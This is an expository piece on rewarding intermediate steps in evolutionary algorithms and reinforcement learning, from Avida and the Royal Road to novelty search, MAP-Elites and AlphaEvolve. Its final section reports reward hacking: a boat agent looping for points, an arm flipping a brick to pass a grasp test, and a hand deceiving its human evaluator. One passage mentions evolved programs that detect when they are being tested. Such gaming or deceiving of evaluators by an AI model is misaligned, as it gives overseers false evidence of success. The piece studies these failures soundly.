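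The evidence comes partly from the 23 parents of the first organisms to perform EQU. Each parent performed at least four of the eight simpler functions, and half performed seven or more, but none of the eight functions was present in all 23 parents.

That evidence alone is weaker than it looks. In the case-study lineage, the parent could not perform NAND only because the lineage had lost it one step before. A function missing from the parent may still have helped an earlier ancestor. The 36 environments with missing rewards are a better test, since the function was never rewarded there. Even so, they show only that no particular *reward* is essential, because most of the functions occasionally appear without one, as Nelson and Sanford found.

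The populations took widely different routes to EQU. It first appeared after as few as 51 steps and as many as 721, although 16 well-chosen mutations could in principle have been enough, and it depended on anywhere from 17 to 43 instructions. No designer could have listed the right sequence of steps in advance, but none had to, because Lenski and colleagues rewarded a broad set of simpler functions, in any order, and the populations found their own ways of combining them. When a trainer rewards only one fixed chain of steps, the learner has no other rewarded route if one of the steps is missing.

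The last step usually depended on the reward for EQU. In 20 of the 23 populations, the mutation that produced EQU also destroyed at least one simpler function. In 20 of the 23, it would have lowered fitness if EQU had not been rewarded. The rewards for simpler functions thus brought populations close to EQU, but the final mutation usually lost some of those rewards. The factor of 32 for EQU was large enough to make up for the loss.

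### Did the experimenters stack the deck?

Lenski and colleagues raise the obvious objection that they chose a target organisms could build from simpler functions and then rewarded those functions. They answer that this is "precisely what evolutionary theory requires", and that EQU never evolved when they removed the rewards for simpler functions.

The complaint became part of a public dispute over intelligent design, the view that some features of living things are best explained by an intelligent cause. Michael Behe, a biologist who holds this view, had argued that natural selection can't produce "irreducibly complex" systems, which stop working if any one part is removed. In *Evolving Complex Stuff*, a reply on the science blog The Panda's Thumb, Richard Hoppe points out that the first EQU organisms fit this definition. In the case study, EQU failed if any of 35 instructions was missing,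 but it had evolved by mutation and selection.

Hoppe also quotes the mathematician William Dembski, another advocate of intelligent design, who objected that the simulation assumes what it should prove, namely that complex systems break down into simpler systems that are or once were useful. Dembski said there is no evidence that the complex machinery of real cells does so. Hoppe answers that an experiment has to set up the conditions of the hypothesis it tests, and that this one also had a control without those conditions. He adds that taking apart a finished system may not reveal its history, because useful stages can disappear. In the case study, for example, the first EQU organism performed neither NAND nor AND, although its recent ancestors had performed both.

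Dembski's complaint does identify a limit of the experiment. The experiment shows that selection can build a complex function when simpler ones are rewarded, but not that any particular organ had useful precursors. Biologists have to establish that from living species, fossils and genes.

Behe dismissed the work as containing hardly any real biology. *Fluctuating environments select for short-term phenotypic variation leading to long-term exploration*, a later Avida paper, argues that digital organisms vary, inherit and compete, so experiments on them are cases of evolution, not simulations of it. That is a fair defence of using Avida to test general claims about selection, but it doesn't show that the rewards in Avida resemble those in nature.

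### Did the rewards contain the answer?

Winston Ewert, Dembski and Robert Marks made a more technical version of the complaint in a 2009 conference paper. Dembski (2009) reproduces the paper's summary in *Deconstructing Avida*. They start from theorems showing that no search method does better than blind search when averaged over all possible problems. If a search does better on a given problem, something must have fitted it to that problem. They call this contribution active information and set out to find where Avida gets it.

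The main source of information they identify is the table of rewards, which they call "stair step" information. They report that Avida does worse without the rewards for simpler functions and better without the instructions that tend to do damage. They also found that a simple evolutionary search reached EQU with far fewer instructions than Avida. Even the choice of do-nothing instruction in the ancestor's genome affected the results. *Minivida*, a simplified web version of Avida, lets visitors switch off the reward for each function and watch the effect.

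They are right that the rewards carry information, and the 50 failed populations of 2003 are among their evidence. But the table specifies only which nine outputs earn processor time, not which instructions produce them or in what order an organism should acquire them. The populations had to find the 17 to 43 instructions themselves. A different program finds EQU faster, which matters to an engineer who wants EQU, but Lenski and colleagues were asking what selection in a population can do.

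The theorems don't settle the matter either. They average over all possible problems, which are mostly problems with no pattern, where the effect of one small change in a genome doesn't help predict the effect of the next. Living things do show a pattern. Nelson and Sanford, who are critics of Avida, cite findings that more than 90% of the genes in the bacterium *E. coli* can be knocked out one at a time without killing it, reducing fitness by no more than about 3% on average. So a mutant usually resembles its parent, and selection can make use of that. How often the intermediate steps towards a particular organ are also beneficial in nature is still an open question, and Avida can't settle it.

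### Are the rewards too large?

Nelson and Sanford object to the size of the rewards. The smallest reward in Avida doubles an organism's rate of reproduction, and the largest multiplies it by 32. They note that researchers consider an effect of 1% to 10% large in nature. With the standard rewards, fitness in their runs rose about 20-million-fold in 10,000 generations. In a long experiment with *E. coli*, growth rate rose by about 48% over the same number of generations.

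Nelson and Sanford then gave all nine functions the same reward and varied its size, with 20 populations at each level. They counted a function as evolved if at least half of the population performed it at the end. When each function raised fitness by 25%, an average of 5.8 of the nine evolved. None evolved at 7.5% or less. Populations that had first evolved the functions under the standard rewards also lost them when the rewards were cut to those levels. Nelson and Sanford put the threshold, the reward at which half of the functions evolve, at about 20%.

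Part of this threshold comes from the mutation rate. Suppose a function needs ten instructions. Nelson and Sanford's organisms miscopied each instruction with a probability of 0.75%, so about 7% of offspring would have an error in at least one of the ten (1 − 0.9925¹⁰ ≈ 0.072). If the function sped up reproduction by less than about 8%, copying errors would remove it faster than selection could spread it. At the 2003 experiment's error rate of 0.25%, the same function would need an advantage of only about 2.5%. This rough calculation leaves out insertions, deletions and harmless changes, but it shows that the threshold changes with the mutation rate. Nelson and Sanford tried a lower mutation rate, but they report doing so only with the standard, very large rewards.

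Their result still matters because an intermediate reward has to outweigh the rate at which errors destroy the behaviour it rewards, and more complex functions need larger rewards because they have more parts that can break. By the same calculation, the 35 instructions of the case-study EQU would need an advantage of about 9% at the lower error rate and 30% at the higher one. The speed of evolution in Avida is not a reliable estimate of its speed in nature, but the comparison between the 2003 environments remains valid because EQU earned the same 32-fold reward in all of them and only the rewards for simpler functions changed.

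### Parasites that raised the standard

Avida's rewards were artificial in a second way, because a human had decided that harder functions should earn larger rewards. Zaman, Meyer and colleagues (2014) removed that difference in *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*. All nine functions gave access to the same resource, harder ones earned no more than easy ones, and an organism needed only one to live on. The ancestor could already perform NOT, so evolving EQU offered no further reward.

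The researchers made no other changes to 50 populations and added parasites, which were also self-copying programs, to another 50. A parasite could infect a host only if both performed at least one function in common, and it then took 80% of the host's processor time. After 500,000 updates (an update is the time in which each organism executes about 30 instructions), EQU had evolved in 17 of the 50 populations with parasites and in none of those without.

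Rewarding the intermediate steps is not always enough for a complex function to evolve. The 2003 experiment and Zaman and colleagues' experiment both rewarded every simpler function, but EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations in 2003 and in none of Zaman and colleagues' 50 populations without parasites. In 2003, organisms gained by adding functions and gained more from harder ones, whereas organisms in the populations without parasites could stay with NOT forever. The two experiments also differed in other settings, including population size and run length, so the comparison is suggestive and not a controlled test.

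The parasites created selection for hosts that used different functions. Once enough parasites could perform NOT, a host that relied on NOT was likely to lose most of its processor time, while a rare mutant that relied on NAND escaped. The parasites then evolved to perform NAND as well. This resembles Skinner's rising standard, except that the parasites' evolution, rather than a trainer, determined when the standard rose.

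Zaman and colleagues found that parasites kept their old functions as they gained new ones, which prevented hosts from cycling back to NOT. Individual parasites often performed four or five functions, while most hosts performed only one. Because of this "memory", as the researchers call it, the simple functions remained dangerous for hosts, and the safe ones were mostly harder.

They checked the explanation in several ways:

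- They replaced the populations with a series of duels between one resistant host and one parasite that could overcome it, so that old parasites did not survive alongside new ones. Hosts became no more complex than without parasites.
- They held the mix of parasites fixed as it had been halfway through an earlier run. Hosts became more complex than without parasites, but less than when the parasites could evolve in response.
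- They replayed the changing mix of parasites from an earlier run. The result was again in between, so change alone was not enough. The parasites had to respond to the hosts in front of them.
- They started with hosts and parasites that could perform only EQU. Hosts first fell back to simpler functions, then levelled off well above the hosts without parasites.

Mutations that swapped one function for another in a single step were also more than ten times as common in hosts that had evolved with parasites. These mutations could let a host escape its parasites without first performing both functions, which would have exposed it to twice as many infections.

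This doesn't answer the objection to the size of the rewards, because losing 80% of processor time is an enormous penalty. It does show that graded rewards for harder functions are not the only way to reach EQU. Competition between evolving organisms can produce a similar pressure, which nobody has to design in nature.

### Behaviour beyond the logic functions

Avida organisms have also evolved behaviour that researchers did not explicitly reward. In *A Case Study of the De Novo Evolution*, Grabowski, Bryson and colleagues (2013) let organisms walk along winding paths of food. An organism's bonus doubled with each new square of the path it reached, and each step off the path cancelled one doubling. These rewards were much denser than those for EQU, because almost every correct move increased the bonus.

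The researchers expected the best organisms to take one step off the end of the path, because they saw no other way for an organism to detect the end. In one of 50 populations, organisms did better on the paths that turned right. They counted their steps and turned back at the end, which avoided the penalty for stepping off. Counting was never rewarded directly and spread only because it improved the walk. It was closely fitted to the four paths the population had evolved on. On a longer, unfamiliar path that turned right, an organism from this line walked to the end and then failed to reproduce.

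*How many mutations does it take to evolve a new function?* (2026) studies a related question in a different system. It starts with a network that computes NAND and mutates the network's connections until it computes another function, such as AND. NAND and AND give opposite outputs for all four pairs of inputs, so a network evolving towards AND starts with a fitness of zero.

Avida starts from an ancestor that a person wrote to copy itself. *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (2026) starts instead from random programs that can't copy themselves, and studies how self-copying evolves together with the ability to solve increasingly hard mathematical tasks. The programs run on a simulated processor that has no multiplication instruction, so they have to evolve loops to multiply. Some evolved to detect whether they were being tested on mathematics or interacting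 with another program, and ran different code in each case, which kept their running time in the test short.

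## When do intermediate rewards slow evolution down?

In the EQU experiment, evolution often succeeded with rewards for simpler functions and never without them. But about a decade earlier, *The Royal Road for Genetic Algorithms* (Mitchell, Forrest and Holland, 1992) reported that a genetic algorithm solved a problem faster after some of the intermediate rewards were removed, even though the problem was designed to suit the algorithm as well as possible.

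### The Royal Road experiment

The target is a string of 64 ones, divided into eight blocks of eight bits. A complete block earns 8 points, but a block with seven ones and a zero earns nothing. Certain groups of adjacent complete blocks also earn bonuses.

| What earns points | Points each | How many in the full string | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A complete block | 8 | 8 | 64 |
| A complete pair (blocks 1–2, 3–4, 5–6 or 7–8) | 16 | 4 | 64 |
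| A complete half | 32 | 2 | 64 |
| The whole string | 64 | 1 | 64 |

The bonuses suit crossover, an operation that cuts two parent strings at the same place and swaps the ends. If one parent has block 1 and the other has block 2, a cut between the blocks can produce a child with both. Many researchers believed that genetic algorithms were powerful because crossover joined short good pieces into longer ones. The bonuses for pairs and halves were meant to guide the search along a "royal road" to the full string.

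The population had 128 strings. Selection capped each string's expected offspring at 1.5 per generation, and each bit had a 0.5% chance of flipping. In a second version, Mitchell and her co-authors dropped the bonuses for pairs and halves but kept the 8 points per block and the 64 for the whole string. Over 50 runs of each version, the algorithm took 590 generations on average with the bonuses and 427 without them, although the researchers had expected it to take longer without them. The difference is about 2.7 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

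The algorithm wasn't short of pieces. A random string has a given block complete with probability 1/256, so a random population of 128 already contains about three of the eight blocks on average, mostly in different strings. The trouble starts when two of them meet:

1. One string acquires blocks 1 and 2 and scores 8 + 8 + 16 = 32. A string that has only block 8 scores 8.
2. The descendants of the first string multiply. Even at 1.5 offspring per generation, they could fill the population in about twelve generations.
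3. They also inherit the founder's other 48 bits, including many useless zeros. This is the hitchhiking that Lenski and colleagues had to rule out in Avida.
4. Strings with block 8 die out, and the population has to discover that block again.

Without the bonus, the string with two blocks scores 16 against 8 for a string with one, so it spreads less abruptly and crossover has more time to combine it with the others. In runs with the bonuses, Mitchell and colleagues found that once a pair appeared, its share of the population rose quickly, while the share of one or more of the separate blocks fell, sometimes to zero. Researchers call this early loss of variety premature convergence. In these runs, the first complete pair appeared after 28 generations on average and the first complete half after 152, but the whole string took 590.

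Both versions still rewarded each complete block. Without those rewards the problem would be a Needle with 2⁶⁴ combinations, too many for any population to search. The experiment therefore shows that adding another layer of rewards can do harm, but it doesn't weaken the case for the rewards for complete blocks. Mitchell and her co-authors also thought the bonuses might become useful on longer strings or with different point values.

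### Longer strings and separate populations

Ochoa, Lutton and Burke later tested longer strings in *The Cooperative Royal Road*, with a different selection method and 50 runs per setting. As a remedy, they also tried cutting the string into segments and giving each segment its own population. To score a segment, the program joined it to the current best segments from the other populations and scored the whole string. A successful segment could then take over its own population but couldn't carry useless bits into the others.

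The table gives the average number of strings the program scored before finding the target. For the separate populations, it gives the best result across the numbers of segments tested.

| Length in bits | One population, blocks only | One population, with bonuses | Separate populations, blocks only | Separate populations, with bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 22,780 | 24,130 | 11,410 | 11,560 |
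| 128 | 66,510 | 94,730 | 32,710 | 30,570 |
| 256 | 215,090 | 327,860 | 85,150 | 87,620 |

At 64 bits, the bonuses made too little difference to distinguish from chance. At 256 bits, a single population took 52% longer with the bonuses. So the bonuses were more harmful on longer strings in this algorithm, contrary to the 1992 suggestion. The harm disappeared with separate populations, which is good evidence that hitchhiking had caused it. However, Ochoa and colleagues knew where the blocks began and ended, and a designer who doesn't know how a problem divides can't divide it as cleanly.

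### A climber beats the population

Whether a population beats a hill climber depends on the climber. The simple climber in the 1992 experiment did worse than the population, never finding the target and scoring at most 38% of the maximum. In *When Will a Genetic Algorithm Outperform Hill Climbing?*, Mitchell, Holland and Forrest removed all the bonuses, so that a string earned only 8 points per complete block, and compared the genetic algorithm with three climbers. One was the climber from the switch examples, which accepts changes that leave the score the same. Over 200 runs, it found the target after 6,179 evaluations on average, while the genetic algorithm needed 61,334.

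The other two climbers kept a change only if it raised the score, and neither found the target within 256,000 evaluations. A block with six ones scores no more than a block with five, so these climbers rejected the intermediate changes needed to complete a block. The successful climber also kept changes that left the score the same, which let it move between rewards.

Its speed follows from a short calculation. Alone, one eight-bit block takes the climber 301.2 flips on average. With eight blocks, only one flip in eight lands in any given block, and the climber has to wait for the slowest of them, which brings in the same harmonic sum as in OneMax:

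301.2 × 8 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/8) ≈ 6,549.

This is close to the 6,179 that the researchers measured. They then asked how fast a population could be if nothing went wrong, and described an idealised genetic algorithm. It generates a completely new random string each time. Whenever the string contains a block not found before, the algorithm copies that block into a saved string. Each random string tests all eight blocks at once, so the expected number of evaluations is only about

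256 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/8) ≈ 700.

This algorithm has an unfair advantage, because someone has to specify which blocks matter. It still shows how much hitchhiking slows evolution. A population is fast if its members test different possibilities in every part of the string, but after a takeover nearly all of them carry the same bits.

Mitchell and Forrest, in *Fitness Landscapes*, explain what a real genetic algorithm needs to approach the ideal. Selection has to be strong enough to keep a good block but slow enough not to wipe out the others. Mutation has to supply new variants in every position, but a high rate breaks up the blocks already found. The designer has to balance these conflicting demands.

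Smaller intermediate rewards slow selection down. In a revised function with 128 bits, each new level of joined blocks added only 0.2 to a basic fitness of 1. On this function, the genetic algorithm reached strings with four joined blocks about twice as often as the hill climber did, and sooner. Neither reached eight joined blocks within a million evaluations, and Mitchell and colleagues call the results preliminary.

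According to Nelson and Sanford's objection to Avida, an intermediate reward must be large enough for selection to outpace copying errors. The Royal Road shows that a reward can also be too large, letting one lineage take over before others can contribute. Avida's rewards were huge but still helped. One likely reason is that Avida's functions share code, so a lineage that takes over with one function also spreads parts of the next. The Royal Road's blocks share nothing, so a string with blocks 1 and 2 is no nearer to block 8.

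### Searching for novelty instead

On the Royal Road, every reward marked a real piece of the solution. In 2011, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley studied a harder case, in which the reward was misleading. A simulated robot had to find its way through a maze, and its fitness depended on how close it was to the goal when time ran out. The maze had dead ends near the goal, and the true route first led away from it, so robots in the dead ends scored better than robots that had started along the true route.

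Lehman and Stanley's alternative, novelty search, ignores the goal while it chooses parents. It works as follows:

1. The designer chooses a description of behaviour. For the maze it was the place where the robot ended up.
2. The program compares each new robot with the current population and with an archive of earlier robots.
3. It calculates the average distance to the k most similar ones, ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ), where μᵢ is the i-th nearest neighbour. A large value means that few robots have ended up near that place.
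4. The robots with the largest values reproduce, and those above a threshold enter the archive.

The program still checks whether any robot has reached the goal, but only so it can stop the search when one has. A robot that ends in a crowded dead end scores badly, however close it is to the goal. Once many robots have ended there, a robot scores better by ending anywhere they haven't yet reached, including the early part of the true route.

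Both searches used the same method for evolving the robot's neural network. In the harder maze, the search that rewarded closeness succeeded in 3 of 40 runs and novelty search in 39. Choosing parents at random succeeded in 4, so rewarding closeness did no better than random selection in this maze. In an easier maze both searches always succeeded, but novelty search needed about 18,000 evaluations on average and the search that rewarded closeness about 56,000.

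They then evolved controllers for a two-legged robot with six joint movements. The ordinary search rewarded distance from the start, and novelty search rewarded new paths of the robot's centre of mass, sampled once a second. In 15 simulated seconds, the best walkers of 50 runs averaged 4.04 metres with novelty search and 2.88 metres with the distance reward. Over 40% of the runs that rewarded distance ended with robots that took fewer than four steps. A robot that lunges forward and falls can travel further than one that has just begun to swing its legs in a rhythm, so a search that rewards distance discards the rhythmic one.

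### How far does novelty get?

Novelty search found the goal partly because the maze's walls limited where a robot could end up, so a search that kept reaching new places would eventually reach the goal. When Lehman and Stanley opened the outer wall, robots could be novel by wandering off in new directions. Novelty search then succeeded in 5 of 100 runs and the search that rewarded closeness to the goal succeeded in 2, which is not a significant difference.

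Cuccu and Gomez (2011), in *When Novelty Is Not Enough*, made the same point with a task that has a much larger range of possible solutions, where selecting for novelty alone had no advantage over selecting for fitness. They also used novelty to keep a population varied while selecting for an ordinary objective, which they present as a way to improve the standard search.

A description of behaviour that leaves out important differences harms the search more than one with many measurements. Lehman and Stanley recorded the maze robot's position 200 times instead of once, which gave 400 numbers per robot, and the search did about as well as before. It did much worse when they described behaviour by the fitness score alone, succeeding in only 11 of 40 runs. All robots at the same distance from the goal then counted as alike, whether they were in a dead end or on the route out of it.

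So the designer still needs some knowledge of the task. As *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search* explains, choosing the description requires knowing which features of behaviour affect success, but not how. For the maze, it was enough to know that position mattered. Designing a shaped reward requires more knowledge than this, but novelty search offers little help in a task where nobody knows what to measure.

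### The Skull that nobody could breed on purpose

Picbreeder was a website where visitors bred pictures. Each picture came from a small network that took a point's coordinates and its distance from the centre and returned the brightness at that point. A visitor saw 15 pictures, picked the ones they liked, and got a new generation of variants. They could publish a result for others to continue from. In *The Picbreeder Experiment*, Stanley reports that after seven years the site had over 1,000 users and almost 10,000 evolved pictures, including recognisable cars, butterflies and faces.

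Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, used six of these pictures as targets. They ran the same evolutionary software as Picbreeder, but a program, rather than visitors, chose the parents by how closely each picture matched the target. They used a population of 150 and allowed up to 30,000 generations.

| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Successes in 20 runs with a target |
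|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 | 14 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 |
| Skull | 74 | 0 |

The visitors who produced the Skull went through 74 generations of 15 pictures, or 1,110 in total, while a failed run with the Skull as its target went through 4.5 million. People chose the Skull's ancestors, which looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, for their own appeal. A program that rewards resemblance to a skull would discard them.

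Even the successful runs produced larger networks than the originals. The Crescent's original network had 7 functions and 7 connections, while the networks that later matched it averaged about 20 functions and 26 connections. Woolley and Stanley think that rewarding resemblance favours small local repairs, each of which adds a little structure, over changes that organise the whole picture. By contrast, visitors who liked a symmetrical shape kept the symmetry in its descendants.

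The researchers argue that even if the program measured resemblance badly, a better measure could make things worse, because the useful ancestors really don't resemble the target. They had also checked their measure on the Simple picture by supplying the correct network layout and leaving only five connection strengths to evolve, and 19 of 20 runs succeeded.

The comparison is also less fair than it looks because Picbreeder's visitors never had to find a skull. They found thousands of pictures, and the researchers later picked targets from these. Woolley and Stanley acknowledge that a visitor who set out to breed the Skull from scratch would almost certainly fail too. They reply that an evolutionary system should perhaps earn credit for producing interesting things in general. That is reasonable for art, but it doesn't help an engineer who needs one particular behaviour.

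Later results also suggest that having a target doesn't in itself make a search fail. According to *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026), evolution towards a single known Picbreeder image still fails, but adding a search for diversity helps, and gradient descent works well if the network's layout is fixed in advance. Gradient descent calculates how to adjust all the connections at once to bring the picture closer to the target. The Picbreeder images are therefore deceptive for a search that grows a network by random changes, but not for every search. Liepins and Vose had similarly argued that a problem can be deceptive under one encoding but not under another.

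### Stages for a task that is too hard at first

Evolution can also fail because no member of the first generation scores better than the others. If every random controller for a robot earns zero, all are equally likely to reproduce, and the population drifts as the climber does on Needle. Roboticists call this the bootstrap problem. Rewarding novelty helps only if the first controllers differ in some way that matters, so designers often make the task easier at the start.

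In 1997, Faustino Gomez and Risto Miikkulainen compared direct and incremental evolution on a simulated predator that had to catch moving prey. Predators evolved directly on the full task tended to settle into mechanical habits, such as moving back and forth, which caught some prey but didn't generalise. Incremental evolution started with prey that was easy to catch and made it harder to catch in stages. At each new stage, the program evolved modifications to the best network so far, which restored variety to a population whose members had become nearly identical. The predators evolved in stages were more effective and more general than those evolved directly.

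The stages in this experiment have two advantages over the Royal Road's bonuses. Catching slow prey requires an easier version of the target skill, so the designer doesn't have to guess which different-looking behaviour will lead to it. The easy task also stops earning rewards once the next stage begins, as in Skinner's method, so a lineage can't survive indefinitely by doing only that task.

Woolley and Stanley mention incremental evolution as a common answer when an objective is too complex to reward directly, but their own result shows its limits. To evolve the image of a skull this way, someone would have had to know that an image of a dish comes first. A designer can make prey slower or a maze shorter without knowing how the finished controller will work, but few tasks are so easy to simplify.

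### Keeping several partial solutions alive

Much of the damage in these experiments happens when the population converges on one partial solution too soon. A designer can keep the intermediate rewards and change how candidates compete for them.

One method gives each function its own limited supply of food. Suppose the organisms that perform function A share 1,000 units, and those that perform function B share another 1,000. If 500 organisms perform A and ten perform B, each organism gets 2 units for A or 100 for B. The rarer function brings each organism fifty times as much food, so it spreads until organisms in both groups get about the same amount each. Under the standard Avida rewards, by contrast, an organism's reward for a function doesn't depend on how many others perform it. Zaman and colleagues' parasites favoured rare functions in a similar way to the limited food supplies.

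Lexicase selection compares candidates on one test at a time instead of adding up their scores. For each parent it chooses, the program puts the tests in a new random order. It keeps only the candidates that did best on the first test, then those among them that did best on the second, and so on until one is left or the tests run out. On the Royal Road, each block could be one test. Suppose 127 strings have blocks 1 and 2, and one string has only block 8. A test that no string passes doesn't eliminate any, so the choice depends on which of the tests for blocks 1, 2 and 8 comes first. A third of the time it is block 8, and the single string becomes a parent despite its low total, which makes block 8 unlikely to disappear.

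*Objectives Are All You Need* (2023) is about solving deceptive problems without explicitly maintaining diversity, which challenges the idea that objectives themselves are the problem. The approach's weakness is that it needs many separate tests that measure different abilities. If every test rewards closeness to the goal, measured straight through the same wall, changing the order of the tests won't help.

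Another method, MAP-Elites, keeps a grid of niches. For a robot built from modules, one side of the grid might be the number of modules and the other the number of joints. Each cell holds the best robot found so far with that combination. The program picks a robot from a random cell, changes it, and measures the result. If the new robot beats the one in the cell that matches its modules and joints, it replaces it. A slow three-module robot competes only with robots that have the same numbers of modules and joints, so it can survive even if a ten-module robot is much faster.

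MAP-Elites is a quality diversity algorithm. *Procedural Content Generation through Quality Diversity* (2019) describes this family of algorithms as combining a search for different solutions with local competition on quality. An offspring may land in a different cell from its parent, so a good design for one niche can become a stepping stone to another. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), which returns to Picbreeder, calls this "goal switching" and cites later experiments in which algorithms that encouraged it performed better.

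In *MAP-Elites enables Powerful Stepping Stones and Diversity for Modular Robotics* (2020), the quality-diversity algorithm found the best single robot for locomotion of the three algorithms compared, although spreading its effort over many niches could have lowered the quality in each. The result fits the stepping-stone explanation, but it concerns only one kind of robot. A designer also has to choose the axes of the grid, which takes the same sort of knowledge as describing behaviour for novelty search.

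### When a language model proposes the changes

In recent systems, a language model replaces random mutation. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, evolves computer programs this way. The model is given earlier programs and their scores and proposes changes to the code. An automatic evaluator then runs and scores the new version. A database inspired partly by MAP-Elites stores a varied set of programs for the model to use. AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a procedure for multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications.

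The AlphaEvolve paper reports that scoring programs on several metrics often improved the result on the one metric its developers cared about. It suggests that programs that do well by different standards tend to be built differently, so the language model sees more varied examples. Lexicase selection and MAP-Elites aim for the same benefit. The claim is plausible, but it rests on the developers' experience rather than a controlled comparison like the Royal Road's. The paper's ablations, which removed parts of the system to see how much each contributed, didn't test the extra metrics separately.

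AlphaEvolve can also grade in stages. The user supplies tests of increasing difficulty, and a program goes on to the next set only if it does well enough on the earlier ones, which saves computing time on bad programs. These tests filter programs, whereas the Royal Road bonuses changed how fast a successful string multiplied. A filter can still mislead the search if a program that would do well on the hard tests fails an easy one, just as the ancestors of the Skull would fail an early test for looking like a skull.

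Language models can do other jobs in an evolutionary search besides mutation. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* lists selecting promising candidates and judging which differences between them are meaningful. The study rebuilt Picbreeder, replacing the human visitors with models that can interpret images. The models set their own goals as they went along, and no overall objective guided the search. The researchers report that the pictures were much better and more interesting than those from earlier automated attempts. This result, like those from the original website, is about finding pictures worth keeping. It doesn't establish whether such a system could produce a particular picture on request.

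## How do intermediate rewards distort what is learned?

In the Royal Road and the maze, intermediate rewards kept a search from reaching its target. They can also do harm when learning goes well, because a learner may become very good at earning the rewards without doing what the designer wanted. Researchers call this reward hacking. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* warns that such failures could be catastrophic in systems like self-driving cars and trading programs. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) reports around 60 examples and traces some to badly designed reward shaping.

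A reward function ranks possible outcomes by their return. In *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, the computer scientist Brad Knox calls a reward function aligned if its ranking matches that of the people who care about the task, including for gambles between outcomes. Suppose a self-driving car earns 10 for a successful trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. These rewards put the three outcomes in a sensible order. But a trip with a 10% chance of a crash has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward function ranks it above staying parked, and most passengers would not.

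An intermediate reward raises the return of every outcome that includes the rewarded step, whether or not the target behaviour follows, so a bad outcome can have a higher return than a good one. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a better learning algorithm may then produce a worse result, because it can find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would miss.

### Collecting the same reward again and again

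In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. When they rewarded it for getting closer to the goal, it learned to ride in circles. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) recount in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that it could collect reward this way indefinitely without finishing the task.

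Suppose the circle's farthest point is 100 metres from the goal and its nearest point is 60 metres away. On half of each lap, the bicycle gets 40 metres closer. If it earns a point for each metre it moves closer and loses nothing for moving away, every lap earns 40 points. Riding straight to the goal from the farthest point earns 100 points once, so three laps earn more. If the bicycle also lost a point for each metre it moved away, the gains and losses over a full lap would cancel out. Potential-based shaping is built on this idea.

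The agent in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) learned a similar loop. In the game CoastRunners, players race boats around a course but score points by hitting targets along the route. OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. Instead, the agent circled in a lagoon, timing each lap to hit three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the course, but scored 20% more on average than human players.

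Human players also earned points for hitting targets, but they were trying to win the race. The agent was guided only by the score, which did not directly reward progress around the course. If each target had counted only once, repeating this loop would have earned nothing, but the boat still might not have finished.

Knox uses a grid to show how a small change in the reward can create or remove a loop. If the agent gets 1 for every move towards the goal, it does best by never arriving, much like the agent on Harutyunyan and colleagues' grid. If it loses 1 for every move until it arrives, its total reward is minus the number of moves, so it does best by taking the shortest route. Subtracting 1 only for moves that don't lead towards the goal also removes the loop, but this goes wrong if someone moves the goal or if the designer has misjudged which moves lead there.

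### Meeting the condition in the wrong way

A reward for an intermediate step needs a test that detects the step, and the test may accept something else. Popov and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, ran into this while training a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another. The arm had 150 time steps, or 7.5 seconds, for each attempt. With a reward only for stacked bricks it learned nothing, because random movements almost never grasp a brick and then stack it. The researchers therefore rewarded the stages separately:

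| Stage | Test | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching | The fingertips are close to the first brick | 0.125 |
| Grasping | The first brick is at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Stacking | The bricks are stacked | 1 |

The test for grasping counts a brick as held when it is above a certain height, which is reliable only if the arm can't get the brick that high without holding it. In one version, the researchers measured the height at the wrong point on the brick, which was on its bottom face according to Krakovna and colleagues. The arm learned to raise that face by flipping the brick over instead of picking it up.

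A stricter test could also require the brick's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the other brick. Krakovna and colleagues suggest these conditions but note that it is easy to forget one. Asking people to judge the outcome avoids the need to write a test, but people can make mistakes too. In another experiment that Krakovna and colleagues describe, a simulated hand learned to hover between the camera and an object, which made the human evaluator think it was grasping the object. Trained models that grade reasoning steps can also be exploited.

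### Stopping halfway

Popov and colleagues also saw the arm grasp the brick correctly but then make no attempt to stack it. To stack the brick, the arm had to lose the reward for grasping before it started to receive the reward for stacking.

A short calculation with their rewards shows how this can happen. Suppose the arm is holding the brick with 100 steps left. If it keeps holding, it earns 0.25 per step, or 25 in total. If it stacks the brick straight away, it earns 1 per step, or about 100. But if the arm is still unskilled, and four out of five attempts end with the brick out of reach and no further reward, trying to stack earns only 0.2 × 100 = 20 on average. The arm does better to hold on, so it gets no practice at stacking and its success rate stays at one in five.

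Stacking is still the best policy for an arm that can do it reliably. The intermediate reward only makes the arm lose reward while it learns how. If the reward for grasping were 0.1, the arm would gain from trying to stack as soon as it succeeded more than one time in ten, but the smaller reward would also guide it less strongly towards grasping.

Other reward schemes change the best policy itself. Suppose the attempt ended once the bricks were stacked, and the arm received a single reward of 1 for stacking them. Holding the brick for five steps would then earn 1.25, so even an arm that could stack perfectly would earn more by holding the brick until time ran out.

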